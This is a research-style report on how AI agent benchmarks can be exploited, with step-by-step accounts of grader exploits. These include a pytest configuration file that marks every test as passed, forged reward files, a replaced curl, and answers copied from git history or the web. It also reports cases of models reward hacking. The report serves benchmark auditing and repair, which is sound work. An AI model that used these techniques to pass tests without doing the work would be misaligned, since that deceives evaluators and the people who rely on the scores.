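# Flaws in AI agent benchmarks that let a system score without doing the task

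## How an agent benchmark produces a score

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for AI agents, together with the code that runs the tasks and grades the results. An agent here means an AI model plus the program that lets it act through tools such as a shell or a browser. A task might be to fix a bug in a code library, change a booking in a mock airline database or find a fact on a website. The score is usually the percentage of tasks completed, and people rely on it when choosing, investing in and deploying models.

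Some agent benchmarks have grading code that gives credit for work no agent did. An exploit is a concrete sequence of agent actions that obtains an undeserved score, and a flaw is the property of the benchmark's code that makes the exploit possible. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ten popular agent benchmarks and produced working exploits for all of them. On nine, the exploit scored close to 100% without solving a single task.

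### One coding task from start to score

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues built *SWE-bench* (2023) from public records on GitHub, where users report bugs as "issues" and programmers propose fixes as "pull requests". They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and dropped any pull request that didn't make at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used subset, has 500 tasks that human reviewers checked.

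Each task has an issue text (195 words on average), a snapshot of the codebase from before the fix (438,000 lines on average), a set of tests, and the human fix, which serves as the reference solution, or gold answer. The agent gets the issue text and the codebase.

The agent works in a container, an isolated software environment that benchmark developers usually build with Docker. The scaffold is the program that passes the task to the model, runs its tool calls and returns the results. EvalScope is one of several toolkits that run these tasks. In the agentic mode of its *SWE-bench* evaluation, the model explores the code through a shell over many turns, edits files and submits a patch.

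The scaffold is easy to confuse with the harness, which is the benchmark's own code for setting up tasks, running the agent and collecting the results. Harbor's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that Claude 4 Sonnet in a scaffold called OpenHands solved 66.8% of the 500 tasks under the original harness and 67.0% under a different one. Both runs tested the same system, so the scores should agree. Changing the scaffold changes the system, so a different score may then reflect a real difference in performance.

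The agent produces a patch, which is text that lists the lines to add and remove. The example in SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* adds one exception type to a list in SymPy, a mathematics library. Whoever is doing the evaluation runs the agent, then submits the patch to SWE-bench's official harness. Each task's submission has three fields: the task's identifier, the model's name and the patch as a string. Nothing else from the agent's container reaches the harness.

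Grading then goes as follows, according to the code in SWE-bench's *Harness API*:

1. The harness starts a new container from the task's stored image, copies the patch in and tries up to four commands to apply it.
2. It copies in an evaluation script, which runs the project's tests. Everything that the script prints goes into a log file.
3. A log parser searches the log for lines that look like test results and builds a table of test names and statuses. The parsers differ from project to project, and programmers wrote their search patterns by hand, as *UTBoost* (2025) describes.
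4. The harness compares the table with two lists that come with the task. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. Pass-to-pass tests passed both times, and they are there to catch a patch that breaks something else.

A task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes, with a small allowance for pass-to-pass tests that the run skipped. The score is the number of resolved tasks divided by the total number of tasks, including those with empty patches or crashed runs. Evaluators do not always use the same total. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research institute runs 484 of the 500 Verified tasks, the ones it could validate on its own infrastructure.

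The evaluator is the part of a benchmark that determines whether the agent did the task. In SWE-bench, it consists of the tests, the script, the parser and the grading rule. In other benchmarks, it may be a string comparison or an LLM judge, which is a language model that reads and grades the agent's answer.

| Step | Data | Who controls the data |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Issue text, codebase, container image | Benchmark developers |
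| Agent's run | Commands and edited files | Agent, within the container's permissions |
| Submission | Patch | Agent |
| Test run | Patched code, tests, script | Both: the developers supply the tests and the script, the agent supplies code that runs beside them |
| Log | Printed test results | Both, because the agent's code can affect what the test run prints |
| Parsing and grading | Search patterns, test lists, rule | Developers, but the input is the log |
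| Average | One verdict per task | Developers |

### The trust boundary

Security engineers would look in that table for the trust boundary, which in a benchmark is the line between what the agent can influence and what the evaluator relies on. In a sound design, everything that crosses this boundary is checked.

SWE-bench grades patches in a new container and discards the agent's workspace, so an agent gains nothing by tampering with programs there. But the harness applies the agent's patch in the new container and runs the test framework in the patched codebase, so the agent's code can affect the test log. The parser still treats the log as if only the developers' code had produced it. Wang and colleagues exploited this gap with a patch containing a nine-line configuration file that makes the test framework report every test as passed.

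Output from the developers' own tests can be treated as the developers' data only if nothing else in the container can alter it. Any benchmark can be checked the same way, by working out who could have written each input to the verdict. A test list on a machine the agent never reached is safe to rely on, but a file in a directory where the agent had write access is not, no matter who first put it there.

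### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, give two conditions for a score to mean what it appears to mean. Task validity requires that an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure. Outcome validity requires that the evaluator returns a positive result if and only if the agent succeeded. Together they form a chain:

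ability ⇔ task success ⇔ positive result

The links between ability and success, and between success and a positive result, can each fail in either direction. Some failures lower scores. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section stopped working properly after outside websites changed. Zhu and colleagues found that this understated one agent's performance in that section by 28 percentage points. Other failures give undeserved credit, either because an agent succeeds without the ability being tested or because it gets a positive result without succeeding.

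Most of the flaws this report covers break outcome validity. Wang and colleagues sort flaws into eight classes, and only one, shipping the answers with the test, is clearly a problem of task validity. An agent that copies the gold answer submits a correct fix without showing any skill at fixing. In most of the other classes, the evaluator can mark a failed attempt as a success.

Zhu and colleagues separate task validity from outcome validity somewhat differently in their own checklist. They found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, by overwriting the benchmark's test files. They classify this as a failure of task validity because the benchmark doesn't isolate the agent from the ground truth. By their own definitions, it looks at least as much like a failure of outcome validity, since the agent gets a positive result without doing the job.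 Another of their cases fits both categories. τ-bench tests customer-service agents, and 38% of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. An agent that returns nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it gets credit. Zhu and colleagues use this as their example of broken task validity, and later list it as a violation of two outcome checks as well.

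Outcome validity can also fail when the agent makes an honest attempt. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents could pass 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with incorrect patches because the tests missed the errors. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, applies a stricter standard. Project maintainers reviewed patches that had already passed the automated grader and would not have merged many of them. A maintainer can reject a patch that fixes the bug, so the gap between passing the tests and being merged is wider than the gap between passing the tests and resolving the issue.

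### Flaws, reward hacking, contamination and hard tasks

People often use "unreliable benchmarks" to describe four problems with different causes, and fixing one does little for the others.

A flaw in a benchmark's code can be found by reading the code, without running a model or suspecting one of cheating. For six JavaScript projects, SWE-bench's harness counts a test as passed unless the log shows that it failed. If the test suite never starts, the log shows no failures. SWE-bench's developers point out in a code comment that every test would therefore count as passed if the browser failed to launch, and the harness now checks for this.

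Reward hacking is behaviour in which a system obtains a high score without performing the intended task. Wang and colleagues give the example of IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. It got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the human fix from the project's commit history. This reward hacking was possible because of a flaw in the benchmark, whose container still held the later commits.

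Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains the benchmark's tasks or answers. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a benchmark of software vulnerabilities from 2024. By 2026 the fixes are public, and a newly trained model scores higher because it has memorized them. Changing the harness would not help. Jimenez and colleagues proposed using tasks newer than the model's training data. They also compared results on tasks from before and after 2023 and found little difference for most models. However, GPT-4 solved 1.96% of the older tasks and none of the newer ones, though they ran it on only a quarter of the tasks.

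A task can be hard or unclear without giving a system unearned credit. About a third of the SWE-bench tasks from matplotlib, a plotting library, have images in the issue text, which a text-only model cannot see, so it will probably do worse on them. The reviewers behind SWE-bench Verified looked for this kind of problem. According to Harbor, they checked that issue statements were clear, tests were correct and tasks were solvable. A task can pass all three checks and still let a patch interfere with the tests, so "human-validated" does not mean that a task is free of exploits.

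### What "before any model runs" means

These flaws are in a benchmark's code from the day it is published, so an auditor can find them by reading the code carefully, before anyone evaluates a model on the benchmark. To demonstrate a flaw, the auditor replaces the model with a script that gives fixed responses.

The simplest such stand-in is a null agent, which does nothing or returns an empty answer and should score zero. A null agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, beating an agent built on GPT-4o. SWE-bench's harness has two related modes. One submits the gold patches, which should resolve every task, and the other applies no patch, which should resolve none. Both are worth running, but neither tests whether a patch can pass by interfering with the tests.

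The demonstration runs the benchmark: containers start, tests execute and the harness computes a score. Anyone who controls the harness can make it print 100%, so Wang and colleagues set conditions to keep the score meaningful. The auditor must start the benchmark through its official entry point, use a default or minimal agent, and alter no files beforehand. The exploit may use only information that a model could observe and actions it could take during an evaluation.

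BenchJack, the auditing tool that Wang and colleagues built, directs a coding agent to read the benchmark's code, list its flaws and write the exploit. The audit therefore runs a model but doesn't evaluate it. The exploit proves that undeserved credit is available, but the audit cannot show whether a given model would take it.

### Why question sets have fewer openings

Older AI benchmarks were mostly fixed lists of questions. On a multiple-choice test, the model returns a letter, and the harness compares it with an answer key on a machine the model cannot reach, so the model cannot edit the key or change the comparison. Guessing, errors in the key and contamination can still distort the score. Guessing scores 25% on average with four options, which is easy to allow for.

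Zhu and colleagues say that agent benchmarks need a complex set-up because the agent needs an environment and tools. They also say that the outcome has no fixed form. It may be a paragraph, a program or a set of changed files, so somebody has to write special code to judge it. Every tool increases what the agent can access, and every special check processes material the agent produced. Abdelnabi and colleagues allow that a trusted, static set-up may be adequate for traditional benchmarks, but they count the container, the configuration files and the scoring code as things that a security agent can attack.

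The difference is one of degree. A question set with free-text answers also has to feed the model's own words to a parser or an LLM judge. The problem can also arise without a shell. In the first SWE-bench experiments, the models had no tools. They received some retrieved files and returned a patch in a single response, and the best of them, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. The grader still applied each patch to the codebase and ran the tests on the result, so even a model that could only write text supplied code that ran during its own grading.

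## Evaluators that share the agent's environment or trust its output

Code that an agent wrote can affect the agent's grading in two ways. If the agent and the evaluator share a filesystem, a process or a container (an isolation failure), the code can interfere with the evaluator's files and programs. If the evaluator takes its verdict from something the agent could have written, such as a test log, without confirming it (trust in untrusted output), the code can produce a false result that the evaluator accepts. One or both of these were the main flaw in six of the ten benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited.

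### How each flaw occurs without the other

An agent can exploit poor isolation without reporting anything false. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto et al., 2026) cites a METR test in which the scorer had already calculated the correct answer. The model copied the answer from the Python call stack, the interpreter's record of the functions in progress and their variables. Because the copied answer is correct, even a scorer that compares answers properly will give undeserved credit. The mistake was to assume that the scorer's variables were private. Running the model's code in a separate process, with the answer held elsewhere, would have kept the answer out of reach.

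OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, keeps the agent and the grader apart, but the grader still trusts untrusted output. The agent works in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own disk and operating system, while the grading program runs on the host computer. The program checks the agent's work by requesting files and settings from the virtual machine, and the agent controls what the machine returns.

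A stronger sandbox would not have helped in either case. Houlamy and colleagues point out that attacks like the call-stack one use only access that the benchmark grants, so a more secure virtual machine would not stop them. Telling the agent to leave the evaluator alone doesn't work either. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), which covers tasks in electrical engineering, argues that isolation has to be "structural rather than instructional" because nothing compels an agent to obey a written instruction, so it removes the answer key and the evaluator's internals from each task package.

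### SWE-bench Verified, step by step

Only the patch reaches SWE-bench's grading container, but a patch can add any file to the project. The exploit by Wang and colleagues works as follows:

1. The harness applies the patch to a clean copy of the project.
2. It restores the test files that the original pull request changed, so an agent gains nothing by editing those tests. Files that aren't on this list stay as the patch left them, and that includes new files.
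3. The evaluation script starts pytest, a widely used test framework for Python. Pytest looks for configuration files with a particular name and loads any that it finds, even if no test refers to them. Projects use these files to register plugins, among other things. A configuration file from the agent's patch gets the same treatment, so the agent's code now runs inside the test framework's own process.
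4. Pytest runs each test and prepares a report of the outcome. It lets plugins amend the report before printing it, and the agent's file uses this feature to change every outcome to "passed".
5. The parser finds a passing line in the log for every required test, and the harness marks the task as resolved.

The developers' tests are correct and run on the patched code. They fail, but the framework prints that they passed. Wang and colleagues also describe a variant that prints the passing lines and cancels the tests, so none of them run.

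In the version they audited, the evaluation script printed marker lines in the log around the test output so the parser could find it, but any program in the container could print the same markers. If the parser found no results between the markers, it searched the whole log. Houlamy and colleagues looked at a later version of the harness, whose code includes a note that a patch can print passing lines. The harness catches this only if the test command also exits with an error, and code running inside the test process can usually make it exit normally.

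A repair could act at any of these steps:

| Step | Mistaken assumption | Repair at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the patch | A patch changes only the project's source code | Reject patches that add or change files the test framework loads automatically |
| Restoring files | Only the listed test files can affect the tests | Restore or remove everything that configures the test run |
| Running the tests | Project code cannot alter the test framework | Run the submitted code in a separate process with fewer permissions |
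| Parsing the log | A line reporting a pass came from a test that passed | Collect results through a channel the submitted code cannot write to |
| Grading | A reported pass is evidence that the code works | Compare the code's outputs with expected values outside the container |

The repairs near the top are easy to make but weak. Blocking a file name takes a few lines of code, but Python has many ways to load code, and an attacker needs only one that the block misses. The block can also reject legitimate solutions, since a real fix sometimes has to change a configuration file. Wang and colleagues patched the harness at several of these steps and then built another exploit that worked on most tasks. The repairs near the bottom take much more work because developers must rewrite how each test reports its result.

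Wang and colleagues classify this exploit inconsistently. Their summary table lists SWE-bench Verified only under trust in untrusted output, while an appendix uses it as the main example of isolation failure. The right label depends on what counts as the agent. Under a narrow definition, the harness isolates the agent well, because the program that worked on the task never enters the grading container. Houlamy and colleagues use a wider definition, in which the agent still acts through its code after it has stopped working. The wider definition is more useful for finding flaws, because the code that changes the results is the agent's, wherever it runs.

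### A parser the patch can replace

SWE-bench Pro has 731 software tasks. In the version that Wang and colleagues audited, the parser that reads the test output was in the same container as the tests, so code in the patch could overwrite the parser before it ran. For Python projects, the exploit did this from an automatically loaded configuration file. Go has no such file, so the exploit used a function that runs when the test program starts. For JavaScript projects, the exploit did not need to overwrite the parser, because the parser accepted structured results from anything the test run printed.

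The grading rule made the forgery easier. It passes a task if

(fail-to-pass tests ∪ pass-to-pass tests) ⊆ tests reported as passed

Every required test must appear among the reported passes. This rule is sensible for an honest run, because a project may have many tests besides the required ones. But it also means that extra names don't affect the result, so the replacement parser didn't need a list of the required tests. It searched the project for anything that looked like a test name and reported every match as passed.

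Among other changes, Wang and colleagues moved the parser to the harness's own machine, where a patch could not overwrite it. This helped, but the parser still read a log from the container, so an agent that could forge the log could still pass some tasks.

### Reward files and test tools in an altered container

FrontierSWE is a benchmark of 17 programming tasks with a time horizon of 20 hours. After the agent finishes a task, the grading script runs in the agent's sandbox under the same user account. The script's last step calculates a reward and saves it to a file. Harbor, the framework that runs the benchmark, reads the score from that file.

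Harbor reads the score from a file that doesn't show who wrote it, so an agent can save a perfect score there before grading begins. If the grading script stops early, perhaps because a file it needs is missing, Harbor records the agent's false score. If the script runs to the end, it should overwrite the false score with the real one. Wang and colleagues therefore also replaced the Python interpreter that the script uses for its last step, so that this step saved the false score again. Several tasks had checks against cheating but skipped some of them if a certain hidden file existed, and the agent could create that file.

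Deleting old reward files before grading, and giving zero when no new one appears, would deal with the script that stops early but not with the replaced interpreter. Wang and colleagues conclude that FrontierSWE needs a separate grading container and tests that the agent cannot see.

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, hides its tests while the agent is working. The agent can generally see anything that was in the container from the start, but the harness copies the tests in right before they run, as *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) explains. This prevents the agent from reading the tests, but not from changing the tools they depend on.

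The test script that Wang and colleagues exploited downloaded an installer for uv, a Python package manager, and then used uv to start the test runner, pytest. The script downloaded the installer with curl, a standard program stored in the container. The agent replaced curl with a program that supplied a fake installer, which installed a fake test runner that reported success without running any tests. Downloading the test software at grading time did not protect it from tampering, because the agent had access to the program that downloaded it.

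*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* cites another audit, of five public terminal-agent benchmarks, in which over 15% of tasks were demonstrably hackable by methods ranging from printing false output to replacing system programs. Terminal-Bench supports removing the agent's administrator rights, which would make system programs harder to replace, but the guideline recommends unrestricted access because permission limits can make a task hard in uninteresting ways. If the agent keeps these rights, the grading has to change instead. Houlamy and colleagues copy only the files that the task asks for into a new container, which leaves the replaced curl behind. They also report that Terminal-Bench has released four versions since 2.0, and that the latest uses a hardened grader.

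SkillsBench, a benchmark of 88 tasks, has the flaws of both Terminal-Bench and FrontierSWE. The agent has administrator rights in the container where the tests later run, and the score comes from a reward file. Wang and colleagues' exploit replaced the test tools throughout the container and blocked attempts to reinstall them. It also saved a winning reward and changed a file that Python loads when it starts, so that any Python program trying to overwrite the reward, even a genuine test run, would write to a decoy instead.

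Even when the agent is separated from the tests, a submission can cheat if the tests share an environment with each other. One Terminal-Bench task requires a program that works in both Python and C. The grader runs the Python side and then the compiled C side in the same container. Houlamy and colleagues found that the Python side can replace the compiled C program with one that prints the expected answer, so a submission whose C side prints nothing can pass. Running each side in its own new container prevents this.

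### Desktop state in OSWorld

The grader scores about 300 of OSWorld's 369 tasks using results it reads from the agent's virtual machine. Wang and colleagues showed that an agent can skip the work and create the file or output the grader checks, with just enough content to pass the comparison. Their repairs also disqualify tasks whose expected value comes from the virtual machine, because the agent could influence both that value and the result compared with it.

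Cheating is harder to define here than in SWE-bench. If a user wants a setting changed, an agent that changes it with a command instead of clicking through menus has arguably done the job. But if an agent produces a spreadsheet containing only the cells the grader inspects, the user still doesn't have a usable spreadsheet. The figure of 300 is therefore best read as the number of tasks whose grading depends on state the agent controls, and producing that state directly may be a fair solution to some of them.

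When a grader reads both the expected and actual values from the virtual machine, a simple fix is to keep the expected values on the host. Checking more of the final state would make a minimal fake harder to produce. Copying files out after the machine has stopped would prevent altered programs from returning false results to the grader, but it would lose anything that existed only in a running program. Houlamy and colleagues name OSWorld as an unsolved case for their own grading method because files alone don't capture the result of many of its tasks.

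### Why one flaw usually covers every task

Benchmarks usually run all their tasks, sometimes hundreds, through the same harness. Wang and colleagues found 219 flaws in the ten benchmarks they examined, and most affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark. Isolation failures were less common than some other kinds of flaw, but they tended to be exploitable on every task, because the exploit interferes with grading steps that all the tasks share and needs no information about any particular task. On SWE-bench Verified, they submitted the same patch for all 500 tasks, and it made no attempt to fix any of the bugs.

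An exploit works on more tasks when the tasks share more grading code. On SWE-bench Pro, the exploit needed different versions for different programming languages because their test tools load code differently. AgentBench covers several types of task and grades its database tasks with separate code, and an exploit of that code didn't work on the other four types.

Sharing can also extend beyond one benchmark, because many developers build on an existing framework and use the arrangement it offers. Houlamy and colleagues compared several:

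- Inspect AI, from the UK AI Security Institute, runs its scorers on the host, but a scorer that needs to run the agent's code typically does so in the sandbox where the agent worked.
- METR's Task Standard runs the scoring code in the agent's container and relies on separate user accounts to keep them apart.
- SWE-Lancer reuses the agent's machine for grading.
- Harbor lets each benchmark choose between the agent's container and a separate one. Terminal-Bench 2.0 uses the agent's container.

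A single flaw in the shared grading steps can raise the score of an agent that solved no tasks from zero to nearly 100%. Flaws in individual tasks have a much smaller effect. A benchmark can have dozens of tasks with weak tests and still produce a roughly accurate score, as long as each one takes a different trick to exploit.

### Running the agent's code without accepting its verdict

Some of this is arguably unavoidable, because an evaluator generally has to run a program to find out whether it works, and a running program can affect its environment. Using a separate container does not fully solve the problem, because the agent's code still has to enter it. DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, runs its tests in a separate container but applies the agent's patch there first, so every file the patch adds is present when the tests run.

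*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Terminal-Bench 3 that supports the objection. The task was to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. The agent submitted an invalid proof along with a setting that switched off Lean's core check. The evaluator ran in isolation and rebuilt the project from scratch, but still gave full marks because the setting was in the submitted file. Across three benchmarks, *BenchShield* found that giving the evaluator a separate environment removes most of the exposure on four of the seven aspects of integrity it defines. Separation had no effect on evaluators that award a pass when something breaks, or on criteria that fail to capture the task.

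An ordinary test runs the agent's code on some input and then checks the output, usually in the same process. Only the first step has to happen in the same place as the agent's code, so Houlamy and colleagues designed their framework, SplitBench, to do the checking elsewhere and keep the code from influencing the verdict.

One of the DeepSWE tasks they converted asks the agent to extend a small scripting language so that it can take every second character of a piece of text. Given "abcdef", it should return "ace". In the original benchmark, a single test file holds the input, the expected value and the comparison, and it runs alongside the agent's code. SplitBench grades the task like this:

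1. After the agent's container stops, SplitBench copies out the files that the agent changed in the directories meant for its work. It leaves behind altered test files and system programs.
2. It adds the copied files to a clean version of the project, in a new container with no network access.
3. A trusted program outside the container, called the Oracle, sends in the expressions to evaluate without their expected results.
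4. A small program inside the container, called the adapter, runs each expression and sends back the value.
5. SplitBench checks the size and format of the reply. The Oracle then compares the values with the expected ones and issues the verdict.

SplitBench's design assumes that the agent's code may take over the whole container, including the adapter. The code can then send back any response, but a message saying that every test passed is useless because the Oracle only compares values. The code can pass only by returning correct outputs for inputs it first receives during grading, which amounts to solving the task if the tests are thorough.

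Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE for SplitBench. SplitBench and the original graders agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons on the same work, so the separation seems to change few honest results. The original graders accepted 230 of 429 attacks written during the conversion, and SplitBench accepted none. SplitBench's result is weak evidence, because the researchers admitted a converted task only after it rejected its attacks.

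In a separate, more informative experiment, an attacking agent received the grading code for each task, but not the expected answers, and was asked to pass without solving the task. Of its 168 completed attempts, 42 passed. None of the 42 used a flaw in SplitBench itself, and 33 exploited weak tests that came with the original tasks. The instructions ruled out escaping the container or attacking the network components, so the experiment tested the grading method and not the sandbox.

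In three of the other passes, the agent's code took over the adapter and supplied the right answers without the implementation the task asked for. One task was to add statistical functions to a software library, but the submission passed the calculations to another library that already had those functions. The Oracle receives only the values, so it cannot check how the code produced them.

The approach also has gaps in coverage. SplitBench cannot grade a task whose result is a running service, or one with a speed target, because the agent's code controls everything in the container where these would be measured. Most DeepSWE tasks include regression tests, sometimes thousands of them, which check that existing features still work. Converting each test would have taken a lot of work, so 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks still rely on the test framework's own report for these tests. An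 agent could forge that report to hide that it had broken an existing feature, but it would still need to return the right values for the new one.

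## Answers and permissions within the agent's reach

Moving the comparison out of the agent's container, as SplitBench does, protects the verdict. But an agent that can find the gold answer and submit it will still get full marks, even from a perfectly isolated grader. This flaw, answer exposure, occurs when the agent can reach the gold answer, or something that gives it away, while working on the task.

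Contamination, by contrast, happens during training. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, distinguishes it from exposure and points out that exposure can affect a benchmark newer than the model, when contamination is impossible. Developers can end exposure by changing the environment, for example by deleting a file or closing the network connection, but no such change will remove an answer from a model's weights. A public bug fix can cause both problems if the model saw it in training and can also look it up during the test.

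### Answer files in plain view

The public GitHub repository for NetArena, a benchmark of network management, contains the questions and answers for all 5,000 tasks in MALT, the largest part of the benchmark. NetArena has 5,030 tasks in total. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that finds each question in the repository and returns the answer next to it. This agent would score 100% on MALT without knowing anything about networks.

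Wang and colleagues say that isolation cannot help, because the benchmark's release includes the answers. That is true of separating the agent from the evaluator, but an agent without a copy of the repository or internet access couldn't read the answers. Deleting them from GitHub now would not undo the leak, since the repository keeps its old versions and other people may have copies, so NetArena needs new questions with unpublished answers. CAISI suggests that developers could share solutions only on request, so that auditors can still get them.

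Wang and colleagues also want NetArena to keep its question templates private, because anyone who has them can prepare a stock solution for each type of question. This is a weaker case of exposure, since an agent that writes correct code from the wording of a question has arguably done the task.

WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web navigation tasks, exposed its answers through the browser. The browser could open local files as well as web pages, and the computer it ran on held a configuration file for each task that included the reference answer. Wang and colleagues' exploit opened the file, read the answer and submitted it. This was enough for 335 tasks, where the grader checks only the text of the agent's answer. Other tasks require the browser to end on a particular page, and the file also contained that page's address.

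The exploit passed all 812 tasks, but to pass those graded by an LLM judge, the script standing in for the agent's model also answered the calls to the judge, which a model under test could not normally do.

In the repaired version, the answers are in separate files and the browser blocks access to local files. Wang and colleagues' next exploit passed only 52 tasks, all through loose text matching. Keeping the answers on another machine would be safer, because it wouldn't depend on blocking every way of opening a file.

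CAISI runs Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a secret string called a flag. It realised that agents had found a flag accidentally left in a task's configuration file.

### The fix in the repository's history

Each SWE-bench container holds a project's files as they were before the bug fix. Git, the program that tracks the project's versions, stores each version as a "commit". Going back to an old commit changes the working files but does not delete the later commits. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) explain in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the history therefore runs up to the day somebody copied the repository to build the container. An agent can search the later commits for words from the issue, display the one that fixed the bug and copy the change, as IQuest-Coder-V1 did.

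Benchmark builders have to remove the later commits as well as restore the old files. Adams and colleagues at the AI developer Poolside found the same flaw in several related benchmarks. SWE-bench Pro and Multi-SWE-bench left the later history in place. SWE-bench Multilingual removes other branches but keeps tags, the labels that projects attach to releases, and a tag on a later release can still lead to the fix. SWE-PolyBench's published container images don't have the flaw, but anyone who builds their own images with its code reintroduces it.

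Adams and colleagues repaired the images by removing all history outside the current branch. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes a more drastic method used at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. Cursor's harness deletes the history before the agent starts, saves the current files as a single commit and restores the original history for grading. This method is less likely to leave later commits where the agent can find them, but it also removes the project's past history, which programmers often consult to learn why a line of code is there. SWE-bench's developers now strip future commits from their images, but Cursor was still using older images, so the fix doesn't reach everyone who runs the benchmark.

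Software elsewhere in the container can also reveal that a fix exists. One SWE-bench Multilingual task concerns a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line tool for processing data. The container image was built after the bug had been fixed and included a fixed copy of jq. Jain reports that the agent ran this copy, failed to reproduce the bug, concluded that someone had already solved it and became more inclined to search for the fix.

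### Answers that anyone can recompute

MLE-bench tests machine-learning engineering on 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. Kaggle gives contestants a labeled training set and an unlabeled test set. MLE-bench makes its own test set by splitting the public training set in two. The agent gets the first part with labels and has to predict the labels for the second. In the version that Wang and colleagues audited, the labels for the second part were in the agent's container, in a directory it did not have permission to read.

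The split can be written as

(training part, test part) = split(*D*, *s*)

where *D* is the public training set and *s* is the seed, a number that starts the random-number generator. The same seed always produces the same "random" split. That is useful to evaluators, who all get the same test set, but it is equally useful to an agent. MLE-bench used a seed of 0, and the script that made the split was in the container. The exploit had four steps:

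1. Read the script to find the seed and the method of splitting.
2. Download *D* from Kaggle.
3. Run the same split.
4. Submit the labels of the rows in the test part.

The agent got a perfect score on 74 of the 75 competitions without opening the protected directory. The permissions worked, but the agent could get the protected material elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues then tested a repaired version, which took the private labels out of the container and drew a new seed each time someone prepared the data. Their next exploit needed neither the seed nor the private directory, because

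test part ⊂ *D*

Every test row was still in the public data, with its label. Many rows kept their original Kaggle identifiers, which the exploit used to look up the labels. Where the script had replaced the identifiers, the exploit matched rows by their other columns. It again won gold in 74 competitions. In the remaining one, a perfect submission only tied the gold threshold, which the repaired version required submissions to beat.

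Wang and colleagues conclude that MLE-bench needs anonymous identifiers throughout. Their own exploit suggests this would not be enough, because matching on the other columns works without identifiers. As long as the labelled rows are public, developers have to block the agent's access to them or use unpublished data.

Both exploits download the Kaggle data, although Wang and colleagues told their auditing tool that an agent may not download files in order to cheat. By those rules the result arguably shouldn't count. But MLE-bench gave its agents an internet connection, and nothing technical stopped them from using it this way. The original version could also be exploited without a download, because its container ran a grading service that accepted unlimited queries and held a leaderboard with the score needed for gold. An agent could therefore work towards a winning submission by trial and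 error. The repaired service checks only a submission's format and limits the number of queries.

### Looking up the answer on the web

An agent with a search tool can find answers that nobody put in its container. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, a different group from the one behind BenchJack, sort these leaks into three grades:

- **Benchmark metadata leakage:** the search results include addresses connected with the benchmark, such as the page of its dataset, but the agent hasn't opened them.
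- **Question-context leakage:** the agent opens a page that contains the question or the passage it came from, without the answer.
- **Explicit answer leakage:** the agent opens a page that contains both the question and its answer.

An agent called Tongyi Deep Research was tested on six sets of medical questions. One of them, MedMCQA, is an older set that study websites have widely copied. The agent found explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions and got 97.5% of those right, compared with 84.4% of the questions for which it had seen only web addresses related to the benchmark.

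The effect on overall scores was much smaller, at most 4%, or about six questions, on a 149-question subset of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. The estimates also assume that questions with and without leaks are equally hard, which is doubtful. On MedQA, the agent did worse when its search results pointed to benchmark-related sites (88.0%) than when they didn't (92.8%), perhaps because it searches more when a question is hard.

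Blocking the website that hosts a benchmark keeps agents from reaching the most obvious copies. CAISI cites a finding by Scale AI, an evaluation company, that models' performance fell by about 15% without access to Hugging Face, where many benchmarks are stored. But Tongyi's agent took one answer from Chegg, a homework site that a block on Hugging Face would not have covered.

How often agents look up answers varies widely. In CAISI's logs, at least 0.3% of Cybench runs succeeded by finding flags or walkthroughs online. Jain had an AI auditor read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. In 57% of them, the model found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word, and in another 9% it took the fix from the repository's history. The CAISI logs came from older models, so the difference between the two results can't be attributed to the benchmarks alone.

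BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure facts by searching the web. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that after processing about 30 million tokens (short pieces of text), agents began to recognise that they were in a test and searched for the benchmark's specification instead of the facts they had been asked to find.

Anthropic revised the BrowseComp scores in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In the multi-agent set-up, an improved detection method flagged 11 questions that the model had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got 8 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the single-agent set-up, Anthropic marked three newly flagged answers as wrong without rerunning the questions, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Rerunning is fairer, because a model that looked up an answer might also have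 been able to find it without the leak. Both corrections cover only the cases that the detection method caught.

### Permissions that widen other flaws

A permission is excessive if the task doesn't require it. Wang and colleagues found that such permissions rarely break a benchmark by themselves, so they rate each one by what it adds to other flaws.

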